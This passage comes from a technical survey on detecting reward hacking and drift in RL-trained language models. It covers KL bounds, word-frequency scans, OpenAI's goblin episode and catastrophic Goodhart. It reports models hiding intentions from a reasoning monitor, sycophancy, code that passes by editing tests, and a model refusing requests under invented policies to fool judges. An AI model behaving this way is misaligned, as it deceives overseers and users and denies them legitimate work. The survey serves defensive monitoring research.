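*MiroMind-M1* (2025), a report on a model for mathematical reasoning, notes that developers often drop the KL penalty to encourage long reasoning. To limit the resulting drift, the model's training adds a repetition penalty between 0 and 1 that is larger the earlier the repetition starts. With this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model trained more steadily on two sets of competition problems.

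*rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports two failed attempts at handling repetition. The first excluded responses that exceeded the length limit from training, which made such responses more common. Many of them contained repetition, and excluding them probably removed the signal against looping. The researchers went back to giving them a negative reward, which helped reduce repetition. The second attempt selected correct responses less often if an n-gram filter found repetition in them. The researchers found on inspection that the filter had often flagged careful reasoning they wanted to keep. A monitor using the same kind of count would raise false alarms on such a model.

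*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, describes a length penalty that compares responses to the same prompt. If enough responses succeed, a chosen quantile of their lengths becomes the reference length. In an invented example with a reference length of 2,000 tokens and a tolerance of 20%, the penalty would start at 2,400 tokens and could reach its maximum at 4,000. Prompts on which few responses succeed carry no penalty, so the policy can still reason at length on hard problems.

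The training also penalized format violations and tool-call errors, but the released MiMo-V2.6-Pro still had a problem with repeated tool calls. Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi replaced the model three days after its September 2026 launch with a version that repeated itself less. Xiaomi counted only identical calls within a single response, so its count would miss a call repeated in a later turn or with slightly different arguments.

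Sampling temperature affects how much repetition appears in a model's output. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), a study of a model that transcribes documents, found that fewer responses hit the length limit at higher temperatures. In early training runs at a temperature of 1.0, such responses were rare, so there were few to penalize, and loops did not decrease under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The developers chose 0.8 to keep some of these failures in the training samples. A repetition monitor that checks only high-temperature training samples could miss loops that users see at a lower temperature.

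The same developers tried a penalty that made recently used tokens less likely during generation. It reduced looping but could also discourage valid repetition, such as the same digit in several cells of a table. Repetition counts from text sampled with such a penalty will also understate how much the policy tends to repeat itself without it.

### Comparing word frequencies

A policy can overuse a word across thousands of responses without repeating it in any of them. To detect this, a team can give the policy and the reference model the same prompts and compare how many of each model's responses contain each word. Counting responses is safer than counting occurrences because one looping response could repeat a word hundreds of times.

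The simplest comparison is a ratio. If 11 of 10,000 policy responses contain a word and 4 of 10,000 reference responses do, the ratio is 2.75. For a word that the reference model never used, the ratio is infinite even if the policy used it only once. Smoothing avoids this by adding a small number, such as one half, to every count. Let a of the policy's n responses contain the word, and b of the reference model's m responses. The smoothed log-odds difference is:

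log[(a + ½) / (n − a + ½)] − log[(b + ½) / (m − b + ½)]

For a rare word, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(1/(a + ½) + 1/(b + ½)). Dividing the difference by this error gives a z-score, which measures how large the change is relative to sampling noise.

| Responses with the word, policy and reference | Responses per model | Raw ratio | Log-odds difference | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
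| 3 and 0 | 10,000 | infinite | 1.95 | 1.3 |
| 11 and 4 | 10,000 | 2.75 | 0.94 | 1.7 |
| 1,100 and 400 | 1,000,000 | 2.75 | 1.01 | 17 |

For a single word chosen in advance, the usual threshold is a z-score of about 2, because chance produces a score at least that far from zero about 5% of the time. A scan of 20,000 words at that threshold would flag about 1,000 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of words, which raises the threshold to about 4.7. If the reference model uses a word in 4 of 10,000 responses and the trained model uses it 2.75 times as often, detecting the difference at that threshold would take about 75,000 responses from each model. A less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of flagged words that are false alarms. Repeating the scan at every checkpoint produces more false alarms.

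Wu and colleagues recommend finding suspicious words in one sample and testing them in another. This also makes the correction for multiple comparisons milder, since each word on a shortlist of 50 needs a z-score of only about 3.3. They add that longer responses give every pattern more chances to appear, so the comparison must adjust for length here too.

A full scan can produce more findings than anyone can investigate. The marketing agency Graphite compared articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 matched topics. Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026) reports that Graphite found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did. Yet the model's overall divergence from human word use had fallen by 19% since Opus 5, from 0.064 to 0.052. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026)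 reports that OpenAI's GPT models were moving further from human word use. Because the overall figure can improve while thousands of individual habits remain, monitoring should track both. To detect drift in training, the comparison text should come from the starting model, since it already has many of these habits.

Word counts suggested that reward training might cause models to overuse certain words before anyone traced a habit to a particular reward. Wu and colleagues report that in 2024 Juzek and Ward identified 21 words, such as "delve", that models overused in scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward's comparisons suggested that training on human preferences plausibly contributed to the overuse, but did not establish how.

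### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows a much clearer link between a reward and a word. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's answers and asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

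The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

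The instruction to be playful explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score responses with those words higher.

OpenAI applied that reward only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread to other prompts. During training, OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions, though the absolute increase was smaller without them because the starting rate was lower. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which some rewarded responses contain the word, developers reuse the model's responses as examples for later supervised training, and the next model uses the word more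 readily. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

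No failing evaluation or unusual training metric had pointed to the problem. A single use of the word "goblin" in an answer is harmless, so there was no reason for quality scores to fall, and such a rare word adds very little to the average KL.

The first count was easy to dismiss for similar reasons. If 1 in 10,000 responses had contained the word before the 175% rise, fewer than 3 in 10,000 would have contained it afterwards. The count also averaged over all of ChatGPT, which obscured any concentration of the word in a small group of prompts. In the later figures, the rate within the Nerdy personality was about 27 times the overall average, so splitting the first count by personality might have revealed the link months earlier. OpenAI also had little basis for judging whether a 175% rise was unusual without knowing how much the frequencies of thousands of other words had changed between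 the two models.

The Codex audit suggests a more direct check. For each word, a program could compare the average rewards of responses to the same prompt with and without that word during training. Reviewers could then notice a word that consistently earns a higher reward before it becomes common. They would still have to read the examples, because many such words would be harmless or useful, such as chemical terms in an answer to a chemistry question.

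### What a count leaves out

OpenAI counted goblins because an employee happened to notice them. It identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit only after it had found the cause. A count of only the first two words tracked would have missed these, and if training had merely replaced goblins with trolls, the count would have fallen and the fall could have been mistaken for success. Scanning every word removes the need to guess which ones to count, but a single habit can then appear as many small increases, none of which passes the threshold. Grouping related words, such as all mythical creatures, would combine those increases.

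A scan of single words also misses habits made of common words, such as a fixed opening sentence or a forced contrast. Including phrases and grammatical patterns would catch more of these habits but would require testing many more items.

The word "frog" shows the opposite problem, since OpenAI found that most of its uses were legitimate, presumably because people ask about frogs. Comparing the policy with the reference model on the same prompts would remove much of this effect, because both would mention frogs when asked. To deal with what remains, Wu and colleagues propose measuring both the share of responses that contain a pattern and the share in which a reader judges at least one use unwarranted. If 50 of 10,000 responses mention frogs and 5 do so without good reason, the shares are 0.5% and 0.05%. A simple search is enough to calculate the first share, but the second requires someone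 to read the 50 responses in context.

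## Reward hacking that leaves little drift

Mentions of goblins spread through ChatGPT's answers with almost no effect on average KL. More harmful habits can spread with nearly as little effect, and a short calculation gives the minimum KL that any such change requires.

### What it costs to make a rare behaviour common

Sort a model's responses into those that show some behaviour and those that don't. If the behaviour has probability q under the reference model and α under the policy, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is at least:

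α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − q))

The divergence is exactly this if training changes only how often the behaviour appears. Any other change to the responses adds to it.

| Share of responses, reference and policy | Minimum KL per response (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 and 2.75 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 | 0.036 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 | 0.60 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2 | 3.9 |
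| 1 in 10,000 and all | 9.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 2 | 6.2 |

The first row is the 175% rise in "goblin", assuming that 1 in 10,000 responses contained the word beforehand. The fourth row describes a policy that hacks half the time, and the drift this causes is still small compared with published runs. Ziegler and colleagues set their controller to 6 nats when they rewarded vivid description and to 10 when they rewarded positive sentiment, for continuations of only 24 tokens. Gao and colleagues reached about 6 nats by picking the best of 1,000 responses, and their reinforcement learning runs went much further. In a run that has already drifted by 30 nats, a hack that appears in half the responses could add as little as 13% to the drift.

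Most of that KL divergence also comes late. When 1% of responses hack, the minimum is 0.036 nats, and at 10% it is 0.60. In the film-review test described earlier, the simplest KL estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats with 512 responses. The first stage of such a hack would therefore be too small to distinguish from noise, even if nothing else about the policy were changing.

A KL penalty may not prevent the hack either. Ziegler and colleagues show that, under a penalty with coefficient β, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). If every hacked response gets Δ more reward than the others, this multiplies the odds of hacking by exp(Δ/β). When β is 0.05, an advantage of 0.46 is enough to take a behaviour from 1 in 10,000 responses to half of them, and when β is 0.001, an advantage of 0.009 is enough.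 A hack that turns a failed test into a passed one typically adds a full point, which is more than either threshold.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

A behaviour can also be rare and still dominate the average reward if its reward is large enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little drift, as measured by KL divergence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

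They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become improbable. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, for example as t⁻². A normal distribution is light-tailed because its tail falls faster than an exponential.

If the proxy reward of the reference model's responses is heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any divergence above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the divergence. The proof builds such a policy:

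1. Pick a high threshold t and a desired gain c.
2. Raise the probability of responses that score above t to c/t, and scale down all the others to make room.
3. Each of the favoured responses earns more than t, so together they raise the average reward by about c or more.
4. The divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/tail probability). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

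If the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability t⁻², it exceeds one million once in a trillion responses. A policy that exceeds one million once in 1,000 responses gains at least 1,000 in average reward, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.02 nats. With a threshold of one billion, the policy needs only one such response in a million for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.00003 nats.

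If the tail were exponential, e⁻ᵗ, the first version of this policy would diverge from the reference model by about 1,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that under any light-tailed distribution, the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. So if the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no drift can't have improved it much, and nearly all of its extra proxy reward must be error. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

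The true reward need not collapse in this case. In the worked example, 999 responses in 1,000 are as good as before, and the training has achieved nothing. A small enough KL divergence also limits the damage. If quality is scored from 0 to 1, a divergence of K nats can lower the average by at most √(K/2), by Pinsker's inequality. This limit is 0.1 at 0.02 nats, but at 3.9 nats it is above 1 and rules out nothing. Average quality is also a poor measure of severity, since one response in 1,000 that deletes a user's files could outweigh modest improvements in the rest.

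The paper also has a more hopeful theorem. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true reward rise without limit, so more drift means a better model. Independence is a strong condition, however. Suppose that the true reward is normally distributed and the proxy makes errors only on mediocre responses, too high as often as too low. If the errors are large enough, the very highest proxy scores come mostly from overrated mediocre responses, and selecting harder for proxy score stops improving the true reward.

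Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The trait that makes a proxy overrate some responses the most, such as padding, may also make those responses bad.

### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, give heavy-tailed scores. The small model's scores on random tokens were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

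Sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so the paper also reports a search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring one was very improbable under Llama, at about 10 nats per token. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in average reward. Ordinary selection among Llama's own responses would gain far more reward for the same divergence.

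They warned that a stronger search might find higher scores, and the 2026 gibberish experiments did so on other reward models, with text that scored up to 26 points above GPT-5's answers. But producing that text would probably still add a lot of KL. At 10 nats per token, using such a 100-token string 1% of the time would add about 10 nats and raise the average score by roughly a quarter of a point. Hacks add little KL when the reference model already writes them now and then.

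The policy also has to sample a hack before training can reinforce it. Ziegler and colleagues' runs sampled two million responses, so a response with a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly never have come up. The policy would have to approach it through less extreme responses that also score well. The theorem shows that a bad policy with low drift exists, but the researchers who proved it think training will more often increase both reward and KL.

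Bounding the reward removes the extreme case. The pass-or-fail rewards of RLVR are already bounded, and a team can clip a learned reward to a fixed range. But clipping causes errors when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose clipped reward would no longer reflect the size of huge gains or losses. Where clipping is unsuitable, a team can compare the mean proxy reward with the median. In the worked example, the mean rises by 1,000 while the median barely moves, which is a much clearer warning than the 0.02 nats of drift.

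### Actions and the situations they lead to

A model that acts over many steps can change its choices only slightly and still end up in very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore distinguishes two divergences. The first compares the actions that two policies choose in the same situation. The second compares how often the policies visit each situation, or each combination of situation and action, a distribution known as the occupancy measure.

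One test case is a simulated insulin controller. Its proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin, so the trained policy makes each dose slightly smaller. The doses stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

As a simplified example, suppose doses vary independently and normally with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and training lowers the mean by 0.1 units. The divergence is 0.005 nats per dose. Over 1,000 doses, the total is 100 units lower on average, more than three times the total's standard deviation of about 32.

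Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments, penalizing either kind of divergence and measuring it with either KL or chi-squared. The figures are median true rewards over five random seeds, using the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
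| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Situations with actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Situations with actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

In the glucose task, penalizing drift in actions left the policy no better than the reference, while penalizing drift in the situations the policy reached reduced the loss by about a third. A variant that compared situations without actions did badly in traffic, where its chi-squared version scored −2.18. The RLHF column has no separate entries for situations because the action and situation divergences are equal when a chatbot writes a single reply. In RLHF, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the spread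 between KL runs with different seeds.

Chi-squared has a theoretical advantage as well. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, with each reward measured in standard deviations under the reference policy:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)) / r

If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and the chi-squared divergence between situations is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If chi-squared is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, which no longer guarantees that the true reward has risen. In principle, a team could have people rate a sample of the reference model's responses once, estimate r, and raise an alarm when the bound stops guaranteeing an improvement.

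Chi-squared is large for the hacks that produce too little KL. For the behaviour that goes from 1 in 10,000 responses to half of them, it is about 2,500. For the once-in-a-trillion response that becomes one in 1,000, it is about a million, compared with 0.02 nats of KL. For the goblin rise, however, it is only 0.0003, so chi-squared doesn't help with a rare habit that stays rare. It is also very hard to estimate from small samples, and an alarm based on this guarantee could go off during harmless changes.

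Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two kinds of divergence to differ once developers trained language models over several turns or with tools. For a coding agent, the situation includes the files it has changed. Each command might look ordinary while the project ends up with its tests disabled. A team that monitors such an agent should add up the KL over the whole episode, because the divergence between the situations reached can't exceed that sum, whereas an average per action can stay low as the total grows. The team could also compare the end states, for example by counting how often the policy and the reference model leave test files altered.

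Both comparisons depend on a reasonable reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that Laidlaw and colleagues had fairly capable reference policies, and that staying close to a poor one limits how good the trained policy can become. Small drift therefore doesn't indicate a good policy when the reference is poor.

### Watching a quantity that training controls

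As noted earlier, an adaptive penalty holds KL near its target, so any extra pull shows up in the penalty coefficient instead. Ziegler and colleagues' controller updates the coefficient as follows:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new coefficient = old coefficient × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 10 nats and the policy discovers a hack that increases its reward. KL climbs to 12, and the controller starts raising the KL penalty coefficient by 2% per update. If KL stays at 12, the coefficient doubles in 35 updates. Once the coefficient is high enough, KL returns to 10. A team that plots only KL sees a brief bump, while the coefficient stays high for as long as the hack yields extra reward.

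For the best possible policy at a given KL, the coefficient equals the extra proxy reward that one more nat of divergence would bring. A sudden rise therefore means proxy reward has become easier to obtain. The policy may have found a hack or learned a real skill, so someone still has to read the responses to tell which.

The average KL can also stay on target while KL rises on coding prompts and falls on writing prompts, so measuring it separately for each type of prompt can still reveal these changes.

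Kwa and colleagues also warn that a policy that has reached its KL target can still increase the proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme. It can keep its KL divergence on target by hacking less often or by letting the quality of its other responses fall. They think the drop in quality is the more likely of the two when the proxy reward is already large.

The same difficulty affects any measurement included in the training objective. *IR³* (2026) proposes an adaptive penalty that keeps an estimate of hacking-related reward below a ceiling. While that penalty works, the estimate will stay near or below the ceiling whether the incentive to hack is weak or strong. If the estimate misses some kind of hack, training can favour that kind because it escapes the penalty.

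Reward hacking has also evaded a monitor that doesn't measure drift, in an experiment described in the survey by Wang and colleagues. Baker and colleagues used a language model to read the reasoning of coding agents, and it detected reward hacking better than a monitor that saw only their actions. When they made the monitor part of the training reward, the agents learned to keep their intentions out of the written reasoning and continued to hack.

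A drift measure can become a target without appearing in the reward. If a team stops runs that set off an alarm, adjusts the recipe and tries again, it will tend to select recipes that don't set it off. Some of these recipes will avoid hacking, but others will produce hacking that the alarm doesn't detect. The survey gives the same warning about early stopping and penalty terms. A team can avoid this problem by keeping at least one measure out of all training decisions until the final check.

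### Flattery, false refusals and code that only passes the tests

Reward hacking is most likely to leave little drift when the reference model already shows the bad behavior to some degree. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Wang and colleagues list a sycophantic tone in their survey as something a policy can adopt with very little KL.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, at low optimization pressure, RLHF increases agreement with false beliefs if the reward model scores agreeing responses higher, on average, than correcting ones. The increase is larger when the reference model's responses are more divided between agreeing and correcting, and small when the model almost never or almost always agrees with the false claim.

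For instance, if the reference model agrees with users' false claims 30% of the time and the reward is 0.1 higher for every agreeing response, the best policy under a KL coefficient of 0.05 agrees 76% of the time. Its divergence from the reference model on those prompts is only 0.45 nats. If 5% of prompts contain a false claim, the batch average rises by about 0.02 nats.

This change is even harder to see in KL early on. When agreement with false claims has risen from 30% to 36%, the divergence on those prompts is 0.008 nats. Counting how often each model agrees would detect the change much better. If a team gave 1,000 such prompts to both models, that rise would be nearly three standard errors.

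Such a count can still mislead if a team takes it only early in training. Shapira and colleagues show that weak optimization can reduce sycophancy while stronger optimization increases it. This can happen when correcting responses score higher on average but a few agreeing responses score extremely well, because stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest scores.

A model that stays close to the reference model also keeps whatever hacking the reference model already does. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives an example from RLVR in which ordinary training reduced the share of hacks by about 10 percentage points. A strong KL penalty, which limits drift, cancelled that reduction and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

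Some fluent hacks are more elaborate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a small AI judge that reasoned before scoring. The trained model learned to refuse a request, cite a usage policy invented to prohibit it, and add an assessment praising the refusal. These responses deceived both the much larger judge used as the gold standard and GPT-4.1, the judge for a popular benchmark. On that benchmark's creative-writing prompts, the trained model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

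Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty by default, because they had not found that one improved performance. The two-outcome formula suggests why a penalty might do little to prevent this hack. Even if the original model wrote this kind of refusal only once in a billion responses, writing it every time need not produce a KL divergence above 20.7 nats, which is well within the range of ordinary RLHF runs. The refusal is also in clear, formal English, so perplexity may not rise much after the first unexpected sentence.

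Human labelers can be just as easy to please. Ziegler and colleagues call their best-known summarization models "smart copiers". After training on 60,000 human labels, the models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. The copied sentences were usually accurate, but the researchers had wanted a model that could summarize by paraphrasing, and they suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it was quick. Copied text is grammatical and easy for a language model to predict once the copying starts, so an alarm for high perplexity would not detect it.

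A program that only passes the tests can differ from a real solution by a few lines. It might recognize the test inputs and return the expected answers, or the model might rewrite the tests. If the reference model cheats in 1 of 1,000 solutions and the policy cheats in all of them, the KL divergence from the reference is at least 6.9 nats per solution, or about 0.007 nats per token in a 1,000-token solution. If the policy cheats only on the hardest tenth of the problems, that minimum averages 0.7 nats per solution over all problems. The code can still look normal. Running it on hidden tests and checking whether the model has edited the visible ones gives more direct evidence of cheating than any measure of drift.

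### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known case of a fluent failure that reached the public. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and attributes the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25. By April 27 the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

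OpenAI's longer account of the failure gives no KL divergence, perplexity or other drift figure for the update or for earlier ones, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a drift monitor would have given a warning.

OpenAI's account gives some reasons to doubt that measuring drift would have exposed the problem. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Measuring the drift from each change separately would not have shown how they interacted. The finished model's total drift would have included all the intended changes, and a shift like the one in the sycophancy example, which averaged 0.02 nats, would have been a tiny part of it.

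OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its pre-release evaluations did not test for it. Its expert testers noticed a change in tone and style but did not identify it as sycophancy. After the rollback, the company said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good.

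## Drift without reward hacking, and the cost of false alarms

Learning to do a task well can produce as much KL as learning to cheat at it. By the two-outcome formula, a policy that goes from solving a problem in 1% of attempts to solving it in 90% diverges from the reference model by at least 3.8 nats on that problem. Increasing a hack's frequency from 1 in 10,000 responses to half of them produces at least 3.9 nats. A monitor that reacts to the size of a change will therefore also raise false alarms in runs without reward hacking.

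### Where benign drift comes from

Learning a new format is one source of drift without reward hacking. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small base models on school mathematics problems. Before training, the models would answer a problem and then go on to write and answer new ones. If a starting model ended its response after the answer 1% of the time, a policy that always ends it there has drifted by 4.6 nats, even if its reasoning is unchanged. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, about two-thirds of the gain in accuracy came from learning to stop.

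Longer reasoning raises the total KL per response even if the drift per token stays the same. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to perform command-line tasks, and output length and performance rose together over the first 150 steps.

The mix of prompts can also shift even if the dataset stays fixed. Like many RLVR programs, the one that Ivison and colleagues used discards a prompt if all the responses to it earn the same reward, because those responses provide no learning signal. As the policy improves, it answers more prompts correctly on every attempt. The program discards these prompts, so harder ones make up more of each batch. KL measured on these batches can therefore change because the prompts did, unless the team uses a fixed set of monitoring prompts.

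### Training without a KL penalty

Many RLVR recipes since 2025 don't penalize the policy for drifting from the reference model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, lists several that perform well without the KL penalty, including DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. The survey also describes tests in which the penalty limited the growth of response length. Two other recipes it covers, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the penalty and also produced substantial improvements.

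*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) directly compares training with and without a KL penalty. In the second stage of training, the penalty pulled the policy back so strongly that its KL fell rapidly towards zero. According to the survey, the policy's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, levelled off. The released models therefore used no penalty. An alarm for high KL would not have gone off in the run with the penalty, although the policy had almost stopped learning.

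The French company Mistral dropped the penalty for a different reason. According to *Magistral* (2025), the report on its reasoning models, the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty, so keeping a reference model in memory wasn't justified. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, removed the penalty to speed up improvement.

Ivison and colleagues also set the KL coefficient to zero. Their 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.4% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and from 20.5% to 29.6% on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. With the same tools, its score on AIME problems rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, although it was trained on terminal tasks. A 27-billion-parameter model improved much less, from 74.2% to 77.4% on the Lite version. Lambert, who worked on the project, reports that a small KL penalty made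 collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

These results show that free drift can accompany large gains, but they don't establish how much drift is normal. Lambert shows the KL curve from one healthy run of a 7-billion-parameter model, trained without a penalty for about a million episodes. Reward climbed while KL rose and then fluctuated. A team would need several such curves from its own training recipe to know whether a given KL value was unusual.

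Other recipes loosen the penalty instead of removing it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it to slow the fall in entropy, but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy because the penalty can otherwise dominate the training loss. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains a model that writes database queries, using a penalty coefficient of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Without any penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy later stopped improving. With the schedule, accuracy kept rising well beyond that point.

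### Harm that isn't hacking

An alarm in a run without reward hacking counts here as a false alarm, but it may still point to a real problem. *APO* (2025), on models that reason about images, reports that training without a KL penalty gave better results for most of training. Performance later declined as the gap from the reference model widened, which the researchers attribute to forgetting. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this.

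*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured forgetting by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then testing it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty left the old skills almost intact. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, made the same gain on the new task at the expense of those skills. Reinforcement learning also kept the model closer to where it started.

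Across both methods, the reference-first KL on the new task predicted how much the model forgot. In the language models, a quadratic curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The 96% that Lambert gives in the RLHF book comes from a toy experiment with a small image classifier. Drift is still a useful sign of forgetting at 71%, but forgetting is a different problem from reward hacking and needs a different remedy.

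The two directions of KL can differ sharply when a policy narrows. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a mathematics model that lost accuracy after its peak as it narrowed to a few ways of reasoning. Its reference-first KL rose much more than its policy-first KL. For example, if the reference model uses two methods equally often and the policy uses one of them 99.9% of the time, the policy-first KL is 0.69 nats and the reference-first KL is 2.8 nats. Plotting both would help a team distinguish this kind of narrowing from new behavior.

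The value of staying close to the reference also depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared a KL penalty with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. At a coefficient of 0.3, the policy with the penalty solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts on a task called PantryPlan, compared with 79.7% for rehearsal. On another task, MathIR, the policy with the penalty solved 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for rehearsal. A drift limit that is harmless on PantryPlan could therefore prevent most of the learning on MathIR.

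Whether a drift alarm is false sometimes depends on what the team wants from the model. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open family of models, reports a run that was extended from 750 to 2,300 steps. The model's score rose from 72.5% to 78.1% on AIME 2025 and from 47.6% to 68.1% on an instruction-following benchmark, but fell from 74.2% to 69.1% on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat. If a drift alarm had gone off at step 1,500, a team building a mathematics assistant would probably have called it false, but a team building a chatbot might not have.

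### Sullivan and Koller's theorems

Reasoning models sometimes write strange or illegible text before reaching a correct answer. Sullivan and Koller ask whether RLVR alone can cause this. They study unusual language that remains useful to the model, and exclude cases that resemble reward hacking, such as a model that repeats one token to score well on a sentiment classifier. If a monitor for reward hacking flagged the useful language, that would be a false alarm.

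They compare the policy with human language instead of with the starting model. For a prompt x, let h be the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and p the policy's distribution. Language drift is:

LD(p) = average over prompts x of KL( h(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) )

Like human-text perplexity, this measure rises mainly when the policy stops writing things that people write. The following three theorems assume that responses have a maximum length and that the human distribution and the models give every possible response nonzero probability.

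The first theorem is that RLVR permits unlimited language drift. Sullivan and Koller represent a training run as any sequence of checkpoints in which expected reward never falls, where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Their proof needs only two checkpoints:

1. Take the starting model.
2. Imagine a policy that answers each prompt with the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct.
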